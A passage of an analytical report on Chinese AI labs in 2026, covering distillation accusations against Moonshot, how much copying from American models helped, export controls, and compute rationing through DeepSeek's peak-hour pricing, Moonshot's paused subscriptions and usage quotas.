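In July the dispute moved from companies to governments when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, then Anthropic's strongest public model, to build Kimi K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in the same week the administration defended open-weight models and legitimate distillation, which Kratsios said had a "vital role" in open development.

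Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied online, pointing out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that building a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record.

K3 is very unlikely to be mostly a copy of Fable. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes weeks or months to train, so most of K3 must have existed before July. But two weeks is enough to add a late batch of fine-tuning data, and MiniMax had switched to a new Claude model within a day. Xia's reply also leaves out the older Claude models, which Moonshot could have been using for months.

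Anthropic's September report gives the Fable claim little support. According to the report, only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu. The exchanges it attributes to Moonshot went mostly to Opus, an older and weaker line. Kratsios may have had other evidence, but researchers objected that the government had shown none, and some also pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

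China's Commerce Ministry gave the first direct official response, in a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It rejected the accusation as baseless, made the same argument about the short interval between releases, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one American lab has. Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because developers of open-weight models generally allow it, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their outputs.

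Many commentators had little sympathy for the American labs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalled that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic is entitled to complain, but not to how much distilling its models helped the Chinese companies.

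### How much the copying explains

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, estimated the size of the February campaigns in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. If each exchange has 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges together total 150 to 400 billion. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. OpenThoughts 3, a large open set of reasoning examples, has about 10 billion.

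The useful amount is probably much smaller than Lambert's range. Most exchanges were for agent work, and in the traffic that Wang and colleagues studied, about 90 percent of the average agent prompt was repeated history. Without the repeats, the 16 million exchanges contain perhaps 16 to 40 billion tokens of new text. That is the size of one or two Olmo 3 fine-tuning sets, and about a thousandth of the text used in V4-Pro's first training phase.

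Reinforcement learning uses far more text than fine-tuning. If a lab trains ten specialists, and each attempts 100,000 tasks 16 times at 20,000 tokens an attempt, together they write 320 billion tokens, eight to twenty times the length of the copied text. Copying can't replace any of this, because a model in reinforcement learning has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert makes this point in Interconnects and notes that writing the attempts is most of the cost.

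The copied text would also take little computing to generate. By the earlier estimate for agents on H20s, eight chips running V4-Pro can answer about 100,000 calls a day, so 16 million calls would occupy about 1,300 H20s for one day, or about 3,000 if the answers were ten times as long. Lambert's description of distillation as "a shortcut to more compute" fits routine data processing. Moonshot or MiniMax could easily have found the chips to generate 16 million exchanges with its own model, but neither had a model as good at agent work as Claude was in February. Anthropic had needed a great deal of training and research to develop that skill.

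The benefit should therefore be largest for a skill that the student's developer hasn't yet learned to train. Lambert agrees that copying can help a lot in such cases and that Claude's agent skills were unusually valuable early in 2026, but doubts that copying was crucial for the Chinese labs overall. Training on a teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, so a lab needs skilled people to turn transcripts into a better model. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have a noticeable effect on V4.

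DeepSeek's results support the sceptics. By Anthropic's February count, Moonshot had taken more than twenty times as many exchanges as DeepSeek. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests that April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored within 1.2 points of V4-Pro on two agent benchmarks, SWE Verified and Terminal Bench 2.0. V4-Pro also beat Claude Opus 4.6 by nearly 12 points on short factual questions, and a model can't get that much knowledge from a small sample of a weaker model's answers. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, and OpenAI says DeepSeek was collecting OpenAI's outputs too. V4's specialists also began with what *DeepSeek-V4* calls high-quality data for each field, some of which could have come from anywhere.

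Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that some Chinese labs don't need distillation. It expects that if American companies blocked the practice permanently, the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent labs most, because the big companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos. Anthropic's September figures cast doubt on this argument. Alibaba, one of those big companies, collected 151 million exchanges, more than all the others combined, at a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Given its many alternatives, it would hardly have collected so many if they added nothing.

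Anthropic reports that distillation gave a large improvement in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these labs collected. It gives no figures, and it has an interest in the conclusion. A Just Security article that calls for sanctions on the labs concedes that the improvement is hard to measure from outside.

Preventing other developers from distilling Claude might also matter less each year. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that strong open-weight models now make good teachers. A developer can get much of the benefit from a Chinese model that anyone may download, and it is hard to tell from the finished student model which teacher it had.

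Copying the outputs of American models most likely saved Chinese labs some months in catching up on particular skills, above all coding agents. Epoch AI expects this pattern from any lab short of compute. The biggest advances have mostly come from the companies with the most chips, so labs with fewer chips are more likely to reproduce an innovation than to find one first. Copying accounts for little of the base models' training and none of the savings from sparse attention or a smaller KV cache.

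### Whether distillation needs chips

Anthropic uses the allegations to defend the export controls. It argues that much of the rapid progress of Chinese labs came from American models, so that progress does not prove the controls have failed. It adds that distillation at this scale needs advanced chips, so limiting chips also limits distillation.

The claim about chips is weak if it refers only to the copying. Fine-tuning a model on 40 billion tokens takes about a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro, so any lab that can train such a model has enough compute to fine-tune it on copied text. Scarcity also did not visibly slow the copying in 2026. Anthropic's counts of it rose nearly twelvefold while the same labs were turning away customers for lack of chips.

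The argument that scarce compute limits distillation is much stronger for the other steps than for the copying itself. The student must already be a capable model, which takes a large training run, and turning copied examples into reliable skill takes reinforcement learning on the lab's own chips. A lab with few chips can collect as many of Claude's answers as a lab with many, but it can do less with them.

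On the opposite reading, the outputs of American models leak past the chip controls. A Chinese lab can benefit from B300s without importing any, by buying the answers of a model trained on thousands of them. Just Security describes distillation as undercutting the logic of the controls "at the software layer". Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that current export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Zhipu has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell it, since January 2025, yet Anthropic was still counting millions of exchanges from Zhipu eighteen months later.

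Lambert argues in Interconnects that getting access to a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling and setting up tens of thousands of chips, and that stopping such access completely seems almost impossible. He still thinks restricting chip sales would have much more effect than restricting distillation. This fits the estimates above, in which the copied text is cheap to obtain and covers only a small part of the work.

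Export controls and distillation also affect different parts of the compute shortage. Distillation helps a lab train a better model sooner, but it adds no chips to serve that model, and a better model attracts more customers who need serving. Alibaba, for example, could collect all the transcripts it wanted and still have too few chips to answer its users in the afternoon.

Distillation reduces the compute needed for serving when a lab uses it to transfer skill from its own large model to a smaller one. Lambert cites a period when Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Opus, and attributes much of that to good distillation within the company. A student model can therefore outperform its teacher, so a lab that distills a competitor's model won't necessarily stay behind.

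### Abilities missing from the outputs

A student model can learn from a rival only through the outputs that the rival's service returns, and providers hide some of what their models write. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, and Lambert thinks this was probably because of distillation. Anthropic withholds Claude's raw reasoning for that reason. Filters also block dangerous answers. Fable, for instance, has strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking.

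The Decoder suggests distillation as one reason Kimi K3 scored far below the leading American models on hacking tests but close to them on general benchmarks. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, those answers would have included a lot of programming and agent work but almost no advanced attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured abilities that anyone copying through an ordinary account could hardly have accessed.

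Anthropic's account of Zhipu is the best direct evidence that filters hinder distillation. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. A filter on one model can therefore push copiers towards a less protected one, and how much capability the student model lacks depends on the weakest filter among the good models it could learn from.

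K3's low scores have other possible causes. Chinese models have trailed American ones at hacking since at least early 2025. Training a model to find working browser attacks also takes long reinforcement learning on specially built practice tasks, which a lab short of chips may postpone. Similar gaps appear on other hard tasks where filters should matter much less. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, for instance, matched Claude Opus 5 on long programming tasks but fell well behind it on expert scientific ones.

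Filters also don't keep a skill out completely. Anthropic reports that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. Researchers could separate the explanations by training two copies of the same base model on a teacher's answers, one with the hacking material and one without, then giving both the same browser tests. Moonshot could run that experiment on K3, and Anthropic on a small model of its own.

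## Rationing by price

Even with more efficient designs and distillation, Chinese labs could not meet demand in 2026 with the chips they had. A lab can ration access by raising its prices. DeepSeek is the easiest lab to follow because it publishes its rates and changed them several times between April and September.

News reports about these changes are easy to misread because an API bill has separate prices for new input, cached input and output. DeepSeek also sells a large and a small model, and since August it has charged double at busy times. In August, its price list showed $1.32 per million tokens for both V4-Flash's output and V4-Pro's new input.

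### DeepSeek's prices from April to September

When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it warned that V4-Pro's throughput would stay limited until new Huawei machines shipped. At launch, V4-Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, while V4-Flash cost $0.14 and $0.28.

DeepSeek almost immediately made the scarce model much cheaper. On 25 April it cut the price of cached input to a tenth of its previous level and took a further 75 percent off every V4-Pro rate until 5 May, according to *DeepSeek slashes V4-Pro API pricing with major discount* (Gülen, 2026). It then extended the offer to 31 May, and made the discount permanent on 22 May. V4-Flash's prices stayed the same, according to Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026), although some reports describe a cut to V4 prices in general. The May announcement didn't lower customers'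 bills, because they had already been paying the discounted rate for four weeks.

On 29 June DeepSeek told customers by email that it would double all V4 prices at peak hours, raising the price of V4-Pro's output from 6 yuan to 12 ($1.77). Its stated reason was "better distribution of resources" and more stable service (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). The surcharge was due to start with the official version of V4 in mid-July, but that version came late. V4-Pro still had flat rates in mid-August, so the surcharge seems never to have taken effect in its original form.

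A larger rise replaced it on 17 August. Most headlines quoted the peak price of a million output tokens from V4-Flash, which rose from $0.28 to $1.32. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that the corresponding V4-Pro price rose from $0.87 to $3.96. Off-peak rates are half the peak rates. The table shows all three prices in dollars per million tokens.

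| Model and period | New input | Cached input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4-Pro, launch price | 1.74 | about 0.145 | 3.48 |
| V4-Pro, late April to 16 August | 0.435 | 0.0036 | 0.87 |
| V4-Pro, from 17 August, off-peak | 0.66 | 0.022 | 1.98 |
| V4-Pro, from 17 August, peak | 1.32 | 0.044 | 3.96 |
| V4-Flash, late April to 16 August | 0.14 | 0.0028 | 0.28 |
| V4-Flash, from 17 August, off-peak | 0.22 | 0.007 | 0.66 |
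| V4-Flash, from 17 August, peak | 0.44 | 0.014 | 1.32 |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September, peak | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 |

The August rates come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The launch price of V4-Pro's cached input is an inference from the later cuts.

Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) put the August price increase at up to 1,100 percent, which is the rise in V4-Pro's price for cached input at peak hours, from 0.025 yuan to 0.30. Few customers' bills rose that much, because cached input had been almost free. The standard agent request in the tests by Wang and colleagues has 64,000 tokens of context, 90 percent of it cached, and a 512-token answer. A task of 20 such requests cost about 6.9 cents on V4-Pro before 17 August. Afterwards it cost 26 cents at peak, nearly four times as much, and 13 cents off-peak.

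In September, V4.1-Flash replaced V4-Flash at lower prices. DeepSeek (2026) said that the new design serves more users at a lower cost and that it was "passing the savings on". In yuan, the off-peak price of new and cached input returned to V4-Flash's pre-August level, but output stayed at double its old price.

### Why charge more at busy hours

A chip costs its owner nearly the same whether it is working or idle, and a lab can't save unused chip time for later. Suppose a lab can do 100 units of work an hour and charges one price all day. Customers want 130 units in each of the day's seven busy hours and 60 in each of the other seventeen. The lab turns away 30 units in each busy hour, has 40 to spare in each of the others, and serves 1,720 units a day.

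If a higher daytime price persuades customers to move 30 percent of their daytime work to the quiet hours, demand falls to 91 units an hour by day and rises to about 76 at night. The lab then serves all 1,930 units, 12 percent more than before, with the same chips. Electricity suppliers have long used this method, called peak-load pricing, and DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares DeepSeek's scheme to theirs.

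A company that can buy as many chips as it likes will also charge more at peak, but only up to a point. Economists' standard result is that it keeps adding chips until

sum over all hours of (earnings per chip in that hour − running cost) = cost of the chip over the same hours

A chip that rents for $2 an hour costs $48 a day. If demand filled it for only seven hours a day, the off-peak price would drop to little more than the cost of electricity, and those seven hours would have to earn the whole $48, or nearly $7 each on top of running costs. If they earned more, a company that could get more chips would add them. A constrained lab can't, so its peak earnings can stay above that level for as long as the shortage lasts.

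DeepSeek charges only twice as much at peak times as off-peak, a far smaller gap than in this example. Its chips are probably busy at night too. DeepSeek says it moves some of them to research and training after the daytime rush, and customers in America are awake then.

DeepSeek first tried night rates in February 2025. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Announces Nighttime API Call Price Reduction, with Discounts Up to 75%* reports that between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, V3 cost half its normal price and R1 cost a quarter. In August 2026, by contrast, even the off-peak rates were higher than the old flat rates. APIYI (2026), which resells access to models, warned its customers that V4-Flash's off-peak output cost 2.4 times as much as before.

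### Moving a job to the evening

Suppose a housing charity in Shanghai wants V4-Pro to write a 100-token summary of each of its 200,000 letters from landlords. Each letter is 1,000 tokens long, like the one described earlier, so the job has 200 million tokens of new input and 20 million of output.

At 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, the charity would pay $264 for the input and $79 for the output, a total of $343. If it started the job after 6 p.m., it would pay $172. The charity would lose nothing by waiting if nobody were going to read the summaries until morning.

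DeepSeek gains more than you would guess from the price. At the speeds LMSYS measured on H20s, the job keeps an eight-chip node busy for nearly eight hours, longer than one day's peak period. Moving the job to the evening frees that node for users who are waiting for replies.

The same job would have cost $104 at any hour before 17 August. The charity can avoid the peak surcharge, but it still pays about 65 percent more than it did in July.

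### Whose working day is off-peak

Peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. China does not observe daylight saving time, so these windows shift by an hour in places that do.

| City | Peak hours in winter | Peak hours in summer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| London | 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 | 02:00–05:00 and 07:00–11:00 |
| Berlin | 02:00–05:00 and 07:00–11:00 | 03:00–06:00 and 08:00–12:00 |
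| New York | 20:00–23:00 and 01:00–05:00 | 21:00–24:00 and 02:00–06:00 |
| San Francisco | 17:00–20:00 and 22:00–02:00 | 18:00–21:00 and 23:00–03:00 |
| Delhi | 06:30–09:30 and 11:30–15:30 | 06:30–09:30 and 11:30–15:30 |

An office in New York pays off-peak rates all day. A German company pays peak rates for most of the morning, and until noon in summer. Programmers in San Francisco also pay peak rates when they work past 5 p.m. in winter.

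Weekends have been off-peak since 23 August, six days after the scheme began. *DeepSeek发布API峰谷时间说明，调休上班周末及中国法定节假日全天均按空闲时段计费* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that public holidays are also off-peak, as are the weekend days that China turns into working days to make up for them. The whole week-long National Day holiday in October was therefore off-peak.

Peak rates now apply for 35 of the 168 hours in an ordinary week. Forkast (2026) wrote that under the June plan, operators of always-on agents would have to move heavy work to quiet hours or absorb the surcharge. An agent that works at a steady rate all week pays about 21 percent more than one that runs only off-peak, and that difference is much smaller than the August rise in the off-peak rate.

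### Other labs' prices

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu also raised prices in 2026. Caixin was already reporting increases at large Chinese developers in April, when DeepSeek was offering its discount, so DeepSeek raised its prices later than they did. But Jiang reports that DeepSeek's permanent discount in May forced ByteDance and Tencent to cut their prices.

By September the price rise had brought DeepSeek level with its domestic competitors. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 cost $1.40 per million tokens of new input and $4.40 per million of output, slightly more than V4-Pro at peak. MiniMax-M3 cost the same as V4.1-Flash at peak. Both comparisons use list prices from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

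OpenAI and Anthropic instead cut prices over the summer. The next table compares the cost of the 20-request agent task on several models at list prices. It assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, though in practice the number varies, and it ignores any cache-write fees. The GPT-6 Luna price comes from Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026).

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the agent task |
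| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.03 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $0.26 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $0.88 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $1.18 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $1.47 |

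The large American models still cost several times as much as V4-Pro, but the price gap has disappeared among small models. OpenAI cut the price of its Luna line from $0.20 for new input and $1.20 for output in the GPT-5.6 version to $0.10 and $0.50 in September. At Beijing's peak hours, GPT-6 Luna costs half as much as V4.1-Flash for this task.

American companies faced the same surge of demand from agents in the spring. If they could add chips over the following months and DeepSeek couldn't, one would expect their prices to fall and DeepSeek's to rise. But the price changes could also have other causes. OpenAI and Anthropic started from much higher prices, so they had more room to cut, and competition from DeepSeek gave them a reason to. Rai describes talk of a DeepSeek "death zone" that would wipe out more expensive or less capable models.

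### Who pays more

The August price rise most hurt people who use V4-Pro interactively during Chinese office hours. For example, a small software team in Hangzhou that runs 200 of these agent tasks every working day, all at peak, would have seen its monthly V4-Pro bill rise from about $290 to $1,090. If the team switched to V4.1-Flash in September, it would pay about $240, less than its July bill for V4-Pro.

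The new prices push customers towards the smaller model more than they drive them away altogether. Customers lose little on agent work, because V4.1-Flash beats V4-Pro on most of DeepSeek's coding and agent tests. They lose more on work that depends on stored knowledge, where V4-Pro did clearly better in DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek originally planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, but Yotta Labs reports that it dropped the plan before that date and kept V4-Pro at its August prices.

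Some customers pay peak prices for off-peak use. APIYI charges its customers peak rates all day because it needs more expensive backup suppliers when DeepSeek runs short of capacity. CloudBase passed on the new rates from 17 August, even to customers with time left on existing orders (*Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment*, 2026).

Customers can also buy V4 from another company, since DeepSeek publishes the weights. Yotta Labs sells V4-Pro at a flat $0.99 for input and $2.97 for output, halfway between DeepSeek's two rates. This is cheaper for a batch job that has to run during Beijing office hours, but more expensive for an agent, because Yotta doesn't discount cached input. The 20-request task would cost about $1.30 there instead of 26 cents.

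On OpenRouter, the price of the April version of V4-Pro can change by about 30 percent in a day. The price of new input fell from $1.28 to $0.888 on 26 November, according to Overfeed's *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). Overfeed attributes such changes to DeepSeek, but its list of price changes also includes V4-Flash, which DeepSeek retired in September, so other hosts must be setting at least some of these prices.

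### Scarcity or an overdue price rise

A price can rise because chips are scarce or because it was too low to begin with. DeepSeek's peak price for V4-Pro's output is 14 percent above its April launch price, and the peak price for new input is 24 percent below its own launch price. Compared with April's prices, the August increase mostly cancelled a promotion.

The promotional price was also probably near or below cost. At the May prices and the speeds LMSYS measured, a fully busy H20 would have earned about $1.77 an hour from this agent traffic, while an older chip plausibly rents for $2 an hour. The August prices raise those earnings to about $3.30 off-peak and $6.70 at peak. DeepSeek may well run its chips more efficiently than LMSYS did, but no chip is busy all the time, and the figures leave out staff and research costs.

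DeepSeek had other motives as well. It was raising a large round of funding and preparing for a stock market listing, possibly within the year, and Rai notes that its founder would have to balance investors' expectations against the cost of new infrastructure. A lab that wants to list its shares has good reason to show that customers will pay. In *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026), the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报) interpreted the price rise as a move upmarket to match a stronger model. Wang Chao, a think tank founder interviewed by the newspaper, had expected DeepSeek to at least match other Chinese models' prices. Wang also made an argument about capacity, that higher prices would protect the service as companies began to use the official version on a large scale.

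Memory chips also became more expensive in 2026, which raises the cost of every new server. This matters most for companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which rent out computing power as well as selling models. The memory shortage is a separate, worldwide one, so American buyers also pay more.

DeepSeek charges double during Beijing office hours because that is when its chips are full. The motives above don't explain this schedule. A company that only wanted to end a subsidy or please investors would have raised its prices around the clock, and it would hardly have exempted weekends within a week. The September price cut also suggests that compute shapes DeepSeek's prices, since it came as soon as the company had a model that needed less compute, though competition may have pushed it to do so.

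The higher off-peak rates are harder to explain. From 17 August, V4-Pro's off-peak prices were above the old flat rate by 50 percent for new input, 125 percent for output and 500 percent for cached input. If DeepSeek had idle chips at night, raising the night price would have kept them idle. Either the chips were also busy at night, or DeepSeek was correcting a price it could no longer afford, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how busy its chips are.

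One test follows from the April warning. If the supply of Huawei machines limited V4-Pro, its price should fall as more machines arrive. V4-Pro's price was the same in October as in August.

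## Rationing by quotas, paused sales and reduced features

DeepSeek could ration its API by price in August because API customers already paid for every token. Its chat app had no paid version, so it had no price to raise. In November DeepSeek limited what each person could do in the app. By then several other Chinese labs had put limits on paying customers too.

### Why not just charge more?

Subscribers pay a fixed fee in advance, so a lab can't raise their price until the subscription runs out. Moonshot's largest plan, for example, costs 13,428 yuan (about $2,000) for a year. A lab that has sold too many subscriptions can stop selling more, but it still has to serve existing subscribers at the price they paid.

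Price changes are also slow. DeepSeek's higher prices took effect seven weeks after it first told customers about a surcharge, but a popular launch can fill a cluster in two days. The lab then doesn't know what price would reduce demand to capacity, and if it guesses too high it loses customers it will want later.

A rough formula shows what else a lab can change:

chip time needed in the busiest hour = customers × share active × requests per active customer × chip time per request

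Suppose a lab has a million subscribers, 5 percent are active in the busiest hour, each active subscriber sends 10 requests, and each request takes 2 chip-seconds. The lab needs a million chip-seconds in that hour, or about 280 chips running continuously. If the active subscribers start using agents that send 200 requests an hour, the lab needs about 5,600 chips.

Pausing sales stops the number of customers from growing. A quota limits the number of requests, and shortening the input limit or withholding a feature cuts the chip time per request. A lab can make any of these changes overnight.

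### The Kimi K3 pause

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model took first place in a web-programming ranking by Arena, a company that evaluates AI systems (Liu and Zhang, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*, 2026). Moonshot's president said the company had its largest one-day rise in annualised revenue on 17 July (凤凰网科技, *Kimi K3发布三天后暂停新会员订阅，月之暗面称算力已逼近极限*, 2026).

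Late on 19 July, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. It said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its estimates and were close to the limit of its clusters. It said it would devote all its existing compute to current subscribers and reopen sales in stages as new compute arrived (full statement in 杨, 2026, *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*).

Moonshot can't have meant "all" literally, because *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that it was still serving K3 through its API. Unlike subscribers, API customers pay more when they use more. Before K3, the $19 international plan covered about 60 agent tasks a month, according to Kimi's *membership overview*. If each task were the size of the 20-request task priced earlier, 60 of them would cost about $53 at K3's API prices. Moonshot's typical tasks may have been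 smaller, but the comparison suggests why the company closed subscriptions and left the API open.

Moonshot also doesn't seem to have raised its API price in response to the surge. At launch it charged 20 yuan per million tokens of new input and 100 yuan per million tokens of output, roughly $3 and $15. The programmer Willison (2026) found the same dollar prices on 27 July, when seven providers on OpenRouter were offering K3. So the pause temporarily stopped new customers from subscribing, but anyone willing to pay by the token could still use the model.

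Moonshot was selling subscriptions again by 19 October, the date of the price list in Kimi's *Membership Subscription Benefits*. It had promised to reopen in batches, so some customers probably subscribed earlier. The plans had changed in the meantime, and the table shows the new ones for China, with agent credits relative to the cheapest plan.

| Plan | Yuan per month | Agent credits | Yuan per unit of credit | Kimi Code (coding agent) |
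| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | 49 | 1 | 49.0 | no |
| Plus | 99 | 2 | 49.5 | yes |
| Pro | 199 | 4 | 49.8 | yes |
| Max | 699 | 14 | 49.9 | yes |
| Ultra | 1,399 | 28 | 50.0 | yes |

The new Chinese plans are close to prepaid blocks of tokens, with credits costing almost the same on every plan. The old international plans gave a discount for size, with about 60 tasks for $19 (32 cents each) and 150 for $39 (26 cents each).

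Moonshot had announced in July that it would split Kimi Code, its coding agent, from the rest of the membership for new subscribers to match compute to demand more precisely, as 每日经济新闻's *月之暗面Kimi称算力紧缺* (2026) reported. The change left Kimi Code out of the cheapest plan. The cheapest new plan in China that includes it costs 99 yuan a month, or 79 a month if paid annually. Existing subscribers can keep and renew their old plans, all of which include Kimi Code. The announcement caused enough worry that the company apologised the next day in Kimi's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026) and assured paying users that their benefits had not changed.

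Both Shen and AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) treat the pause as a sign that Chinese labs struggle to serve a growing user base. Shen links it to the export controls. It is fair to blame the controls for how little spare capacity Moonshot started with, but this launch could have overloaded any lab, since nobody can install a new cluster in two days.

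### Coding plans

Labs limited coding subscriptions first. Zhipu cut sales of its Coding Plan to 20 percent of their previous level in January, Caixin reports. It then raised its prices in February and March, but neither measure was enough, and on 13 April it refunded some of the plan's users.

In late February, Alibaba Cloud was using very low token prices to attract OpenClaw users, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. But in April it stopped selling its basic coding package and kept only a premium one, which often sold out. Tencent Cloud, Baidu and ByteDance put periodic quotas on their cloud services to limit high-frequency use.

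Under Kimi Code's earlier rules, each subscriber had an allowance that refreshed every seven days and a separate limit on use in any five-hour period. The weekly allowance limits the total cost of serving each subscriber, but it doesn't limit demand when everyone works on the same afternoon. Suppose the chips can do 1,000 units of work an hour, and 300 subscribers start agents that each use 10 units an hour. Together, the agents need 3,000 units an hour, three times what the chips can do. If each subscriber may use only 15 units in five hours, the group can use at most 4,500 units in that time. The chips can do 5,000, so some people wait at first, but the backlog clears.

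Kimi also limited the allowance to personal development and to three tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and warned that using other tools might count as abuse. Anthropic had similar trouble with OpenClaw on its own subscriptions. A flat fee works when a person has to read the output and type the next request, because that limits usage, but an agent can run all night without that limit.

Moonshot also changed how it counts use. Each Kimi feature once had its own quota, such as 20 presentations, and a simple task used as much of it as a difficult one. Moonshot replaced these quotas with a single pool of credits, which it deducts according to the resources each task consumes. The new plans have no weekly limit on coding but keep the five-hour limit. Moonshot may have dropped the weekly limit because it has more chips, or only because the shared pool now limits use instead.

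### DeepSeek's free users

DeepSeek's service went down for nearly 12 hours in late March, according to Caixin. The company introduced limits on free users much later, which Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* described on 17 November. Some people reached a daily limit after less than two hours of use and saw a notice attributing it to busy servers. The maximum length of a single input fell to about 40,000 characters. Users could also no longer continue long conversations that had been inactive for more than seven days, and some users could not continue theirs after 72 hours.

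DeepSeek published no policy and gave no reason for closing old conversations, but its storage system may explain why. After 72 hours DeepSeek may delete the disk copy of a V4.1-Flash conversation's cache, and the chips must then process the whole conversation again. For a conversation of 300,000 tokens, that would take an H20 about 16 seconds at peak speed, and probably two or three times as long in practice. Writing a short reply takes less than a second of chip time. A user who returns after a week to add one line is therefore among the free users who take the most chip time. The match between the cache limit and the 72-hour blocks could be a coincidence.

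The limits mainly affect people who revise papers, organise long documents or keep up role-playing conversations for days or weeks, and hardly affect those who ask a few short questions. One user told Yicai that he would gladly pay, but DeepSeek had no paid option for him.

DeepSeek may soon offer a paid plan. A developer found quota-management code in the app's web version that mentioned a "coding plan", and users suspect that DeepSeek is making the free service worse to prepare them for a paid one. A company about to charge would have that incentive. But in November the limits brought in no revenue, and demand elsewhere was very high. V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 15 November, more than any other model. An industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek might have to make trade-offs among training, its paid API and free chat. The limits could reflect both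 a shortage of compute and a plan to charge.

### What the model can do and what users get

DeepSeek's models accept a million tokens, but its app accepts only 40,000 characters at a time. In English, that is about 9,000 tokens. In Chinese, it is between 40,000 and 80,000 tokens by Moonshot's rule of thumb of one to two tokens per character, though DeepSeek's software may split text differently. In either language, the app accepts less than a tenth of what the model can read at once. A user can paste a long document in pieces, but each piece uses some of the daily quota.

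Through the same company's API, V4.1-Flash reads a full million tokens for 30 cents or less, but users need an API account and a program to call it. The app doesn't offer this capability, even for a fee.

Reports about a new model usually quote benchmark scores, which testers obtain with the full context and often with the longest reasoning. These scores are a poor guide to how the model performs in a free app with a 40,000-character limit. For instance, an app user has no simple way to reproduce V4-Pro's result on finding details in a million tokens.

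Some reductions are harder to notice than an input limit. Shen reports that many users found K3 slower than the best American models, which could be due to its size, large batches on crowded chips, or both. A lab could also shorten the model's reasoning at busy times, which would lower V4.1-Flash's scores on DeepSeek's difficult benchmarks by up to about nine points. Users would get slightly worse answers and no error message.

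### Did free use go first?

In 2026, labs made cuts in a different order from the one the allocation rule predicts. Under that rule, a lab short of chips would first cut whatever earns least per chip-hour, which should mean free chat, very long contexts and agent use on flat-fee plans.

| Month | Use | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | Flat-fee coding | Zhipu cut sales to 20 percent of earlier levels |
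| February | Free app | ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over Spring Festival |
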